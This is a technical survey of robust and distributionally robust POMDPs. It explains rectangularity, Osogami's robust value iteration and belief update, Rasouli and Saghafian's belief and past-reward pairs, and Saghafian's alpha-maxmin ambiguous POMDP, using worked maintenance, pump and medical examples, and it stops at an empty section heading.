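# Robust and distributionally robust POMDPs: formulations and why they are hard to solve

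## Partially observed decision problems and robust decision problems

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The agent has to choose its actions based on observations that depend on the state. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, lists applications including machine maintenance, robot navigation, treatment planning and the control of invasive species. The standard theory assumes that every probability in the model is known. A robust POMDP has a set of possible models instead, and the aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose worst result over the set is as good as possible. In a distributionally robust POMDP, the set contains probability distributions over the unknown quantities.

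Robust and distributionally robust POMDPs combine two older models, the POMDP with known probabilities and the robust decision process with an observed state. Both older models have well-developed theories, and the difficulties of combining the models are hard to understand without them.

### Acting without seeing the state

The common ancestor is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent sees the state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s,a). Usually the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead carries the weight γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since the current state contains everything that bears on the future, the agent needs no memory, and some best policy simply assigns one action to each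 state. The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ]

Value iteration solves it by starting from any guess for V, putting the guess into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result.

A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′,a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent sees o instead of s′. Spaan identifies two sources of partial observability. A sensor may be noisy, or several states may produce the same reading.

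Either way the agent now needs memory, and it can do much worse without it. Spaan illustrates this with a small example from Singh and colleagues, which has two identical-looking states and two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns 1, while the other action leaves it in place and earns −1. The two actions swap roles between the states. With γ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state earns 10. An agent that always takes the same action earns −8 at best, and one that tosses a coin at every step earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between the two actions and earn at least 8, even if its first guess is wrong.

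Storing the entire history of actions and observations would supply the memory, but the history grows without limit. The usual substitute is the belief b, a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′,a) Σₛ T(s′ | s,a) b(s) / Pr(o | b,a)

The denominator is the total probability of observing o, and it makes the new belief sum to 1. The belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, so an agent that keeps only b can do as well as one with perfect recall. The POMDP therefore becomes a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. As Spaan states explicitly, the agent must know T and O, because both appear in the update.

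Machine maintenance, one of the classic POMDP problems, supplies an example small enough to follow through every formulation. A machine is either worn or sound, with probability 0.5 each, and its condition does not change during inspection. An inspection produces either an alarm or silence. The alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is worn and 0.2 if it is sound. After one alarm the belief that the machine is worn is

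0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

A second alarm raises the probability to about 0.94. Silence after the first alarm instead returns it to 0.5, so the agent can forget both readings and act as it would have at the start.

### Values as a maximum over alpha-vectors

Although beliefs form a continuum, the value function over them has a simple shape when the number of steps is finite. In the machine example, suppose that running the machine earns 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is worn, repairing it earns 0 in either case, and inspecting it costs 1 because the machine has to stop. The agent may inspect at most once, and there is no discounting. It then has six possible plans: run, repair, or inspect and follow one of four rules for responding to the result. Only three of the six are best at some belief.

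| Plan | Payoff if worn | Payoff if sound | Best when the belief in "worn" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at once | −10 | 10 | below 0.3 |
| Inspect, then repair after an alarm and run after silence | −3 | 7 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Repair at once | 0 | 0 | above 0.7 |

The two payoffs in each row make up an alpha-vector: one number per state, giving the expected result of the plan if that state is the true one. An agent that is unsure of the state averages the numbers, with its belief as the weights. At even odds the inspection plan is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 7 = 2, and the other two plans are worth 0. The value of a plan is thus a linear function of the belief, and the value of the whole problem is the highest of these lines at each point:

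V(b) = max over α of Σₛ α(s) b(s)

Longer horizons work the same way. A plan for several steps is a tree, with an action a at the root and a smaller plan for every observation that may follow. If αₒ is the alpha-vector of the plan that follows observation o, the vector of the whole tree is

α(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s,a) Σₒ O(o | s′,a) αₒ(s′).

With finitely many actions and observations there are finitely many trees, so the value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. It is therefore convex, and it tends to be high where the agent is nearly certain of the state and lower where it is less certain. Exact algorithms build the vectors representing these linear functions backwards from the last step and discard those that are not optimal for any belief. The number of candidates grows very fast with the horizon because each observation can be followed by any plan that is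 one step shorter, and Spaan notes that exact solution is typically feasible only for small problems.

The argument relies on T and O having single, known values. Otherwise a tree has no definite payoff in each state, so no single vector can represent it.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

In practice, the probabilities usually come from data. An engineer counts transitions in old records and uses their frequencies as the nominal model, the single best estimate. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy's value depends on these probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under the nominal model may do badly under probabilities close to it.

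A robust MDP replaces the nominal model with an uncertainty set, the set of all transition probabilities that the modeller considers possible. Write R(π,P) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when the true probabilities are P. The problem is then

max over π of min over P of R(π,P),

and the result is the robust value, the best expected reward that a policy can guarantee. One can read the minimum as the move of an opponent, conventionally "nature", who picks the member of the set that hurts the agent most. No such opponent need exist. The guarantee is useful anyway: if a statistical procedure produces sets that contain the true probabilities 95% of the time, the robust policy will deliver at least its computed worst-case value at least 95% of the time.

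Two kinds of set are especially common, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings et al., 2024) gives a fast method for each. An interval set puts a lower and an upper bound on every transition probability. An L1 ball contains every distribution p for which the sum of |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| over all next states s′ is at most a radius d, where p̂ is the nominal distribution.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, worth 0, 5 and 10, with nominal probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The nominal expectation is 5. If the probability intervals are 0.1 to 0.5 for the poorest state and 0.2 to 0.6 for each of the others, nature starts with every probability at its lower bound and has 0.5 left to assign. It raises the poorest state to its upper bound of 0.5 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the middle state. The worst distribution is therefore (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with an expectation of 3.5.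 For an L1 ball of radius 0.4, nature moves half the radius, 0.2, from the richest state to the poorest, which gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and an expectation of 3. Both calculations require only sorting the next states by value and making one pass through the sorted list.

### Rectangularity

These calculations treat each state-action pair in isolation, which is valid only if nature's choice for one pair does not restrict its choices for the others. This assumption is called rectangularity. In its stronger form, (s,a)-rectangularity, the uncertainty set is a product of separate sets U(s,a), one for each state-action pair. Interval sets have this form, as do L1 balls with a separate radius for each pair. The weaker form, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent of each other but lets the constraints link different actions in the same state.

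With linked actions, it matters whether nature chooses before or after seeing the agent's current action. Suilen and colleagues construct a case where the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature chooses first, but only 55 if nature sees the action first. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the order makes no difference because nature can choose a separate worst-case response to each action in advance.

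Without any rectangularity, optimal policies for robust MDPs may have to depend on the whole history, and even evaluating a given policy can be NP-hard. But the rectangularity assumption is often false. If one unknown wear rate drives the transitions in twenty states, a rectangular set allows a different wear rate in each state, and the resulting policy guards against situations that cannot arise.

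### Three facts that make the robust MDP manageable

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, showed that under rectangularity the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the robust problem. For the discounted problem with an (s,a)-rectangular set, three of them matter most. (The sets also have to be closed, so that a worst member exists.)

To begin with, nature's minimum breaks up into small separate problems, one for each state and action. The robust Bellman equation is

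V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min over p in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′) ],

which differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum. Value iteration still works, and each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. For intervals and L1 balls the extra cost per round is the sorting just described.

Second, a memoryless policy suffices. Given V, the agent can take an action that attains the maximum in each state, without randomising. It may need to randomise when the set is only s-rectangular.

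The third concerns whether nature can change the model over time. Under static uncertainty, nature chooses one model at the start and keeps it, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose again at every step. Iyengar (2005) proved that the two robust values are equal, even though nature has more options under dynamic uncertainty. Suilen and colleagues state this result for an agent and a nature that both use memoryless policies, while Grand-Clément proves a version in which both may use the full history. Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced the same distinction independently of Iyengar, as time-stationary and time-varying models.

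To outline the proof, let V solve the robust Bellman equation, and for each state and action let nature pick a distribution that attains the inner minimum. By rectangularity, these choices together form a model in the set. Against this fixed model, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with optimal value V, where memory doesn't help. So static nature can limit the agent to V, even if the agent uses its history. Conversely, the memoryless robust policy guarantees V against dynamic nature, because the inner minimum covers the worst nature can do at each step. The static and dynamic values therefore both equal V.

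Rectangularity removes the opportunity to learn, as an example from Grand-Clément's notes shows. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, but the agent does not know which is which. Both states lead back to the start. With γ = 0.9, if nature fixes the good action once (the static case), the agent can choose at random on the first visit, observe the result, and choose correctly from then on, for a guaranteed value of about 4.29. If nature can change the good action before every visit (the dynamic case), the agent learns nothing from past visits and the value falls to about 2.37. The requirement that exactly one action is good links the two actions, so the uncertainty set is not (s,a)-rectangular and the static and dynamic values can differ. If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, nature could send both actions to the bad state,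 and both values would be 0. They would be equal only because the agent would have nothing left to learn.

### Uncertain probabilities and a hidden state together

Now suppose that the maintenance engineer does not trust the figures for the alarm. The alarm goes off with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the machine is worn, and between 0.1 and 0.3 if the machine is sound. For a single inspection, the worst case is easy to find. It is the least informative alarm in the set, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and it lowers the payoffs of the inspection plan from −3 and 7 to −4 and 6. If the machine is equally likely to be worn or sound, the plan still guarantees an expected payoff of 1, so it remains better than running or repairing the machine at once.

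The belief, however, is no longer unique, since one alarm is now compatible with any probability of wear from 0.7 to 0.9. A hidden state also gives the agent a reason to remember and learn, which it did not need to do in the rectangular robust MDP. Suilen (2026), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, reports that static and dynamic uncertainty no longer coincide in this setting. A memoryless policy was already insufficient in the ordinary POMDP, but there the belief could serve as the state. Can anything play that role when the agent cannot compute its belief? And can nature's minimization still be split into separate problems when the meaning of one alarm depends on the probabilities in both states?

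## Robust value iteration over beliefs

*Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Osogami, 2015) gave an early answer to both questions. Its agent still keeps a single belief, which it updates with the worst-case probabilities, and a minimax theorem still splits nature's choice into separate problems. Earlier work on POMDPs with imprecise probabilities had other aims. Itoh and Nakamura, for example, looked for a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary member of the uncertainty set, which does not guarantee its performance under the other members.

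### The robust Bellman equation

Osogami's model uses the joint probability p(s′,o | s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ and produces observation o. Each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set P(s,a) of such joint distributions. Nature chooses from each set separately, so the model is (s,a)-rectangular. The sets must also be convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is a member too. If Vₙ(b) is the robust value at step n when the agent's belief is b, then

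Vₙ(b) = maxₐ min over p of Σₛ b(s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′,ₒ p(s′,o | s,a) Vₙ₊₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action a and observation o under the same p.

In the robust MDP, the value of each next state is fixed, and nature chooses only how likely that state is. In the robust POMDP, nature's choice of p also determines the next belief, and so the value that follows each observation. The minimum over p therefore doesn't obviously split into one problem per state.

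In the maintenance example with the uncertain alarm, nature always picks the least informative alarm. This makes inspecting less valuable, so it is the best plan only when the belief in "worn" lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a narrower range than under the nominal model.

Rectangularity has the same drawback for sensors as for a shared wear rate. If a machine can reach the worn condition from either of two earlier states, nature may pick a different error rate for the same sensor in each case, and the robust value can be lower than it would be if the sensor had a single error rate. The maintenance example avoids this because inspection leaves the machine's condition unchanged.

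### Why the value function stays convex

Osogami proves that Vₙ is convex in the belief for any finite horizon. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the value is zero. Suppose that Vₙ₊₁ is a maximum over some set Λ of alpha-vectors, possibly an infinite one. When this maximum goes into the Bellman equation, the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels against the probability of the observation, and the value of taking action a becomes

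Q(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s,a) + γ min over p of Σₒ max over αₒ in Λ of Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ p(s′,o | s,a) αₒ(s′).

For a fixed p, this is a sum of maxima of linear functions of b, so it is convex. But nature then minimizes over p, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex, because it can have a peak where two of them cross.

Treating the expression as a zero-sum game resolves this difficulty. Nature picks p, and the agent picks one alpha-vector αₒ for each observation. A minimax theorem by Loomis implies that the order of the two choices doesn't affect the value if both players may randomise. Nature gains nothing from randomising, because an average of distributions in a convex set is already in the set. But the agent may need to randomise, so after the order is swapped, its options are all weighted averages of the vectors in Λ, known as the convex hull of Λ.

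With the agent's vectors chosen first, nature's problem does separate. It can minimise in each state on its own, and the result is a new alpha-vector:

α(s) = r(s,a) + γ min over p in P(s,a) of Σₛ′,ₒ p(s′,o) αₒ(s′).

Each such vector is linear in the belief, and Vₙ is their maximum, so it is convex. Once the agent's vectors are fixed, the same distributions are worst for every belief. This corresponds to the separation by state in the robust MDP, but it requires the agent to consider mixtures.

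A small example shows why mixtures matter. A pump is of type A or type B, and the agent cannot tell which. When the pump restarts, it springs a leak on one side. In type A, the leak is on the left with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, while in type B it is always on the left. The agent sees nothing, opens one side, and earns 1 if the leak is there. (Neither restarting nor opening a side costs anything, and there is no discounting.)

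| Choice after the restart | Guaranteed if type A | Guaranteed if type B |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left side | 0.2 | 1 |
| Open the right side | 0.2 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If x is the believed probability that the pump is type B, the robust value is the larger of 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.8x. The 0.5 comes from the coin toss and applies up to x = 0.375. A backup that considered only the two pure choices would give 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5 for a pump known to be type A.

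### How many linear pieces there are

The convex hull contains infinitely many mixtures, so Osogami's backup must consider infinitely many combinations of vectors. He adds that Λₙ is generally infinite because the robust value function is not necessarily piecewise linear. Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2019) describe his result the same way in *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity*.

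Curved uncertainty sets cause this problem. If the set is a disc of distributions over three next states, nature's best choice can move continuously along the boundary as the belief changes, and the value can then contain the square root of a quadratic in b. But interval sets and L1 balls are polytopes, sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and for them the number of pieces stays finite at every finite horizon. Osogami's paper omits the short argument for this.

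Suppose that Λ is finite and that each P(s,a) consists of the distributions p with Cₛp ≤ dₛ, for some matrix Cₛ and vector dₛ. Nature's problem at belief b contains products of b(s) and p, so define yₛ(s′,o) = b(s) p(s′,o | s,a). In terms of y, nature has to

- minimise Σₒ U(o)
- subject to U(o) ≥ Σₛ,ₛ′ yₛ(s′,o) α(s′) for every o and every α in Λ,
- and Cₛyₛ ≤ b(s)dₛ, Σₛ′,ₒ yₛ(s′,o) = b(s) and yₛ ≥ 0 for every s.

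This is a linear program in which the belief appears only on the right-hand side of the constraints. The substitution also works when b(s) = 0, because the constraints then force yₛ to be zero.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value whenever that value is finite. The dual of a minimisation is a maximisation whose objective coefficients are the right-hand sides of the original constraints. So b appears only in the dual's objective, and linearly, while the set of feasible dual solutions is the same for all beliefs. That set has finitely many corners, and at least one is optimal for each belief, so the value is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of b, one for each corner. Taking the maximum over finitely many actions keeps the number of linear functions finite, and the same argument then applies to the step before.

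The dual solution also contains the agent's mixing weights on the vectors in Λ, which sum to 1 for each observation. The hull contains infinitely many mixtures, but only those at the corners of the dual can matter. The pump example has two of these, the fair coin and "always left". A mixture that opens the left side with probability 0.7 guarantees 0.38 for type A and 0.7 for type B, a pair that lies on the line between those two vectors.

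Even when the value function has finitely many pieces, their number can be enormous, as it often is in an ordinary POMDP. At an infinite horizon, the limit may have infinitely many pieces even if the uncertainty set is a polytope.

### Convergence under discounting

Osogami's second theorem is that the values converge as the horizon grows if γ is below 1. After one robust backup, any two candidate value functions V and U over beliefs differ by at most γ times the largest gap between them before the backup. At a belief where V's result is higher, this follows if the agent uses the action that is best for V and nature responds with the distribution that is worst for U. The immediate rewards cancel, leaving only the discounted difference in future values. The same bound holds with the roles reversed. Each backup therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the robust MDP. With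 γ = 0.9, 44 backups reduce the initial error to less than 1% of its size.

The theorem also implies that nature's worst-case choice does not depend on the time step when the horizon is infinite. It may still depend on the belief, so nature can keep changing the probabilities as observations come in, and the uncertainty remains dynamic rather than static.

### Backups at selected beliefs

Exact value iteration is expensive even for ordinary POMDPs. Osogami therefore adapts point-based value iteration, which keeps only the alpha-vectors that are best at a finite sample of beliefs. For each sampled belief b and action a, his algorithm solves the following problem:

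- minimise Σₒ U(o)
- subject to U(o) ≥ Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ p(s′,o | s,a) α(s′) for every o and every α in Λₙ₊₁,
- and p(· | s,a) in P(s,a) for every s.

U(o) is the future value that observation o contributes. Nature tries to lower it, but the constraints keep it at least as high as the value of the agent's best reply to o. The problem is convex because the sets are convex, and it is a linear program when linear inequalities define the sets. No substitution is needed because b is fixed. For each action, the algorithm combines the worst-case distributions p* from the solution with one maximising vector αₒ per observation to form a new alpha-vector. It keeps only the vector with the highest value at b, so there are never more vectors than sampled beliefs.

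The published algorithm forms a new vector that has the right value at b but can be too high at other beliefs. In the pump example at x = 0, nature sets the probability of a left-hand leak in type A to 0.5, so opening either side is a best reply. If the algorithm selects "left", the new vector is (0.5, 1), which gives a value of 0.65 at x = 0.3, where the true robust value is 0.5. Mixing the two replies according to the dual weights in the linear program's solution fixes this. Here, mixing them equally and then minimising separately for each pump type gives (0.5, 0.5), which is correct at x = 0 and never too high elsewhere.

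The error matters because Osogami uses these vectors as lower bounds. He puts the point-based backup inside heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which maintains lower and upper bounds on the value function and uses the gap between them to choose which beliefs to examine next. The value function for any fixed model in the uncertainty set can serve as the initial upper bound, because letting nature choose the model can only reduce the value. The initial lower bound is the value of repeating one action forever, with nature's worst response computed as if the state were visible. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) also combines HSVI with linear programming, for problems with several candidate models.

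For his main example of an uncertainty set, Osogami lets every probability range from 0 up to a multiple of its nominal value:

0 ≤ p(s′,o | s,a) ≤ p̂(s′,o | s,a) / κ.

The paper's statement that κ is greater than 1 must be a misprint, because the upper limits would then add up to less than 1 and no probability distribution could satisfy them. Osogami's patent application for the same algorithms, which Justia reproduces, requires κ to lie between 0 and 1. His 2012 paper *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, from which he takes the set, has the same requirement but calls the factor α.

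With κ = 0.5, each probability can at most double. In the earlier example with next states worth 0, 5 and 10 and nominal probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the worst distribution is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Its expectation is 2, which is also the average of the worst half of the outcomes under the nominal probabilities. The 2012 paper proves more generally that, in MDPs, planning for the worst case in such a set is equivalent to using the nominal model and averaging only over the worst fraction κ of outcomes at each step. A modeller can therefore choose κ as a degree of caution instead of estimating the error in each probability.

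### Updating the belief while acting

A policy over beliefs is useful only if the agent can work out its current belief. Bayes' rule requires a single p, and the agent only has a set. Osogami's robust belief update fills the gap with the worst case. After taking action a at belief b, the agent solves the same optimisation problem as in the backup, obtains p*, and applies Bayes' rule to the observation o that it received:

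b′(s′) = Σₛ p*(s′,o | s,a) b(s) / Σₛ,ₜ p*(t,o | s,a) b(s),

where t also runs over the possible next states.

In the maintenance example, the update after one alarm gives a belief of 0.7 that the machine is worn, which is the least informative belief the intervals allow.

Unlike an ordinary posterior, the new belief depends on the agent's rewards. For a type A pump with equal payoffs on both sides, nature's worst case is a 0.5 probability that the leak is on the left. If finding a leak on the right earned a reward of 3 instead of 1, the worst case would be 0.75, because the agent's two choices would be equally good at that probability. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the belief is a tool for planning rather than an estimate of where the leak is.

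### The Heaven and Hell experiment

Osogami tested robust HSVI on Heaven and Hell, a standard small POMDP. An agent moves between locations, with a penalty of 1 per step, until it reaches either heaven, which gives a reward of 1, or hell, which gives a penalty of 10. The agent always knows its location, but at the start heaven is equally likely to be on the left or the right. It can make a detour to a sign that shows which side heaven is on. The discount factor is 0.9.

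Only the sign's error probability is uncertain. Its nominal value is 0.1, but the true value may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1/κ. Ignoring travel costs and discounting, an agent that picks a side blindly expects a reward of −4.5 at the end of the trip. An agent that follows the sign expects −0.1 if the error probability is 0.1, but −1.2 if it is 0.2. The largest travel cost that justifies the detour therefore falls from 4.4 to 3.3. At an error probability of 0.5, the sign is worthless and the agent should go straight to one of the two sides. A nominal policy can therefore include a detour that a robust policy would omit.

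Osogami (2015) reports that the algorithm found the robust policy in 24 seconds and that the policy is robust against the uncertainty. The numerical results are in the paper's supplement.

The experiment is an easy test of the theory. Up to 0.5, a higher error probability makes the sign less informative whatever the agent believes, so nature's best choice is always the upper limit. The robust problem therefore has the same value as an ordinary POMDP with the error probability fixed at that limit. The pump example is harder because nature's best choice there depends on what the agent is likely to do next.

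### What the agent learns about nature's choice

The robust belief update gives the correct belief only if nature chose the computed worst case. Whether this is a defect depends on what the agent sees after each step, and readers of the paper disagree about that.

Nakao and colleagues write that Osogami, like them, assumes the agent can observe the realised probabilities at the end of each period. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), class Osogami's model as one with dynamic uncertainty in which the agent moves first. In their framework, the agent never directly observes nature's choice. They mention that Nakao and colleagues make the special assumption that the agent observes nature's earlier choices, but do not attribute this assumption to Osogami.

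Osogami's paper is ambiguous about whether the agent learns the p that nature chose. His Bellman equation evaluates the next step at the belief computed with that p, which is natural if the agent learns it. But in his description of how to act, the agent receives only an observation, and he introduces the robust update precisely because p remains uncertain. In the patent application on Justia, which is clearer on this point, the device that selects actions receives the observed value and then calculates the worst-case probabilities itself. The procedure for acting therefore favours the reading in which p stays hidden.

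If the agent does learn p after each step, the theory is consistent, but the robust update is unnecessary because the agent can apply Bayes' rule with the true probabilities. A single belief then summarises the history again. The agent also knows when nature departs from the worst case and can exploit it. With a type A pump, it would learn the probability of a left-hand leak before opening a side, and would earn between 0.5 and 0.8.

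If p stays hidden, the robust update can lead to a policy without the promised guarantee. With the same pump, the agent computes a worst case of 0.5 and concludes that both sides are equally likely to leak. Either side then looks optimal, so suppose it always opens the left. If the true probability of a left-hand leak is 0.2, the agent earns 0.2 on average, well below the robust value of 0.5. This happens because its belief was wrong and it no longer chose a side by coin toss, which had justified the robust value.

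The value remains valid even if the agent never learns p, at least for a finite horizon. Each alpha-vector α in Osogami's exact backup describes a plan in which the agent takes an action, receives an observation, draws one of the next vectors with its mixing weights, and follows that vector's plan. Because the backup already minimises over nature's choices in every state, this plan earns at least α(s) from each state s, whatever nature does. The agent can follow it without updating a belief. Learning p would not raise the guaranteed value either, provided that nature also sees the agent's observations. Nature can then play its worst case at every belief, and an agent that knows this strategy can work out p without seeing it.

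This equality depends on the sets being convex. Suppose that the probability of a left-hand leak in type A can only be 0.2 or 0.8. An agent that learns which it is can guarantee 0.8, while an agent that does not can still guarantee only 0.5. Under Osogami's assumptions, the two readings agree on how much the agent can guarantee but require different ways of acting. An agent with hidden p has to keep to its randomised plan or track all the beliefs that its observations allow.

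## When the true probabilities are never revealed

Osogami's robust update reduces the set of beliefs consistent with the observations to a single belief. In the maintenance example, the alarm goes off with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the machine is worn and 0.1 to 0.3 if it is sound. After it goes off, the belief that the machine is worn can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose the agent must now repair the machine or run it, and that repairing a sound machine or running a worn one costs 5. The worst belief for repairing is 0.7, with an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The worst belief for running is 0.9, with an expected cost of 4.5. No single belief gives both of these costs. At 0.7, for example, the expected cost of running is only 3.5.

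An agent that never learns nature's choices must therefore keep a set of beliefs. Rasouli and Saghafian (2018), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that even this set does not contain enough information for choosing actions, and they propose dynamic programming equations for a larger set.

### Why past reward matters

The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and at each step nature picks from a set of distributions over the next state and observation. An agent that sees all of nature's past choices needs only one belief. Otherwise, each sequence of choices that nature could have made leads to its own belief. Under s-rectangularity, the set of these beliefs is a sufficient statistic for predicting what may happen next.

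To choose an action, the agent must consider both future rewards and what it would already have earned under each model, because it maximizes its worst-case total reward and does not see rewards as they arrive. Suppose that two models are still possible. Under model 1, the agent has earned 0 so far and can expect 10 more. Under model 2, it has earned 8 and can expect 5 more. An agent that considered only future rewards would guard against model 2, even though model 1 gives the lower total, 10 compared with 13.

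Rasouli and Saghafian give an example in which this changes the decision. A physician has treated a patient without knowing whether the patient was healthy or sick, and must decide whether to treat again. If the patient was healthy, the treatment did a lot of harm and the patient is still healthy. If the patient was sick, it did less harm and cured the patient with probability 0.5.

| | Patient was healthy | Patient was sick |
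|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −50 | −20 |
| Worst future reward if treated again | −4.5 | −10.25 |
| Worst future reward if not treated | −5 | −10 |
| Worst total if treated again | −54.5 | −30.25 |
| Worst total if not treated | −55 | −30 |

The physician should not treat if only future reward counts, since −10 is better than −10.25, but should treat if total reward counts, since −54.5 is better than −55. In an ordinary POMDP, past reward can't affect a decision because it is the same whatever the agent does next. Past reward matters here because both it and the patient's present condition depend on which history is the true one.

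### Dynamic programming over pairs

Rasouli and Saghafian therefore pair each possible belief b with the expected reward ρ that the agent has earned so far if b is correct. The set Θ of all such pairs (b,ρ) is their information state, which contains everything the agent needs to choose actions. If two histories lead to the same belief, the agent needs to keep only the pair with the lower past reward.

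The equations run backwards from the last step, where the value is the lowest expected final reward over the pairs. At each earlier step t, the agent's action a (which may be random), nature's distribution p and the worst pair come from a single problem:

max over a of min over p and (b,ρ) in Θₜ of ρ + γᵗ E[ r(s,a) + γ Vₜ₊₁(Θₜ₊₁) ].

The expectation uses b and p, and updating every pair with the new observation gives the set Θₜ₊₁. The value Vₜ(Θₜ) is the expectation at the solution. It excludes ρ because the earlier steps account for the past reward.

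The equations compare actions after the agent has seen its observations, so the action they favour may not belong to the plan with the best guarantee at the start. Suppose that after an alarm the agent can either repair the machine, which costs 3.6 if it was sound and nothing if it was worn, or call an expert for a fee of 1. After silence it pays nothing. Once the alarm has sounded, the worst expected cost of repairing is 0.3 × 3.6 = 1.08, so calling the expert is better. Before the inspection, the order is reversed. The probability that the machine is sound and the alarm goes off is at most 0.15, so a plan to repair has an expected cost of at most 0.54, while a plan to call the expert can cost up to 0.6, because the alarm may sound with probability 0.6. The order changes because nature's choice determines both how likely the alarm is and what it implies about the machine's condition. Rasouli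 and Saghafian rely on rectangularity to prevent such reversals, but when the state is hidden, separate sets for each state do not prevent them.

### How the set of pairs grows

If nature has finitely many options at each step, the agent can solve these equations exactly by enumeration. It lists every sequence of choices nature could have made, computes the resulting pair of belief and past reward for each, and works backwards over all the sets of such pairs it could reach.

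The list can become very long. Rasouli and Saghafian bound the number of pairs by the number of sequences over the whole horizon. For a rectangular set, this bound is a product with one factor per step, so two options per step give more than a million sequences over 20 steps. They present the bound as an advantage over storing the full history, which grows with every step, but the bound also grows with the length of the horizon.

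If the agent's observations carry no direct information about nature's choices, two uncertainty sets with the same convex hull lead to the same optimal policy and value. The agent can then replace a set with its corners, which still form a rectangular set. For an interval, this reduces infinitely many options to the two endpoints. This fails if the agent learns nature's choices, as in the example of the pump with only two possible leak probabilities.

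The uncertain alarm has four corners, which give beliefs of 0.7, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9 after one alarm. Ten inspections allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of corners, but ten alarms in a row lead to only 121 different beliefs. Every inspection costs 1 whatever the machine's condition, so the past reward is the same for every sequence, and 121 pairs of belief and past reward are enough. Such a reduction is less likely when rewards depend on the hidden state.

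### Randomised actions and private monitoring

The agent's expected loss also depends on what nature sees. In another example from the same paper, the agent has two actions, and nature decides which of them leads to a loss of 100. The agent always loses 100 if nature sees the action first, but otherwise it can toss a coin and lose 50 on average. Rasouli and Saghafian conclude that there is always an optimal deterministic policy when nature sees the agent's actions, which would greatly reduce the number of policies to search.

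That conclusion does not always hold when the agent does not see nature's choices. With a type A pump, nature sets the probability of a left-hand leak before the agent picks a side to open. Seeing the agent's choice afterwards doesn't help nature, because the leak has already occurred. Choosing the side by coin toss therefore still guarantees more than always opening the same side.

Rasouli and Saghafian also relate the robust POMDP to a zero-sum game with private monitoring, in which each player receives private, noisy signals about the other's actions. They state that every s-rectangular robust POMDP has a corresponding game of this kind with the same value, and that the optimal policies of the agent and nature form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of that game. In such an equilibrium, each player does as well as possible at every stage given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes'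 rule wherever the rule applies. Methods for either problem could therefore help with the other. The paper contains no numerical experiments, so it does not show how large a problem the equations can handle.

### Weighing the worst case against the best

A second approach keeps a single belief and also makes the degree of caution adjustable. Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, starts from a finite set M of complete models, one of which is true. The agent has no probabilities for them. For each model m, let

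H(b,a,m) = Σₒ Pr(o | b,a,m) Vₙ₊₁(b′ₘ)

be the expected future value if m is true, where b′ₘ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives under m. The Bellman equation of the ambiguous POMDP is

Vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) r(s,a) + γ ( α minₘ H(b,a,m) + (1 − α) maxₘ H(b,a,m) ) ].

The number α, which is unrelated to alpha-vectors, measures the agent's pessimism on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers only the worst model when α = 1 and only the best when α = 0. Economists call this rule α-maxmin expected utility, and it dates to work by Hurwicz and Arrow in the early 1950s. Value iteration converges as before.

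In the maintenance example with the original payoffs, the inspection plan earns −4 or 6 under the worst alarm. The best alarm, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raises these payoffs to −2 and 8. The parameter changes how readily the agent inspects:

| α | Inspect when the belief in "worn" is |
|---|---|
| 1 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 0 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |

At α = 0.5, the policy is the same as under the nominal alarm. They match because the intervals happen to be symmetric, but this still shows how far an intermediate α can move away from the worst case.

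### When the value function is convex

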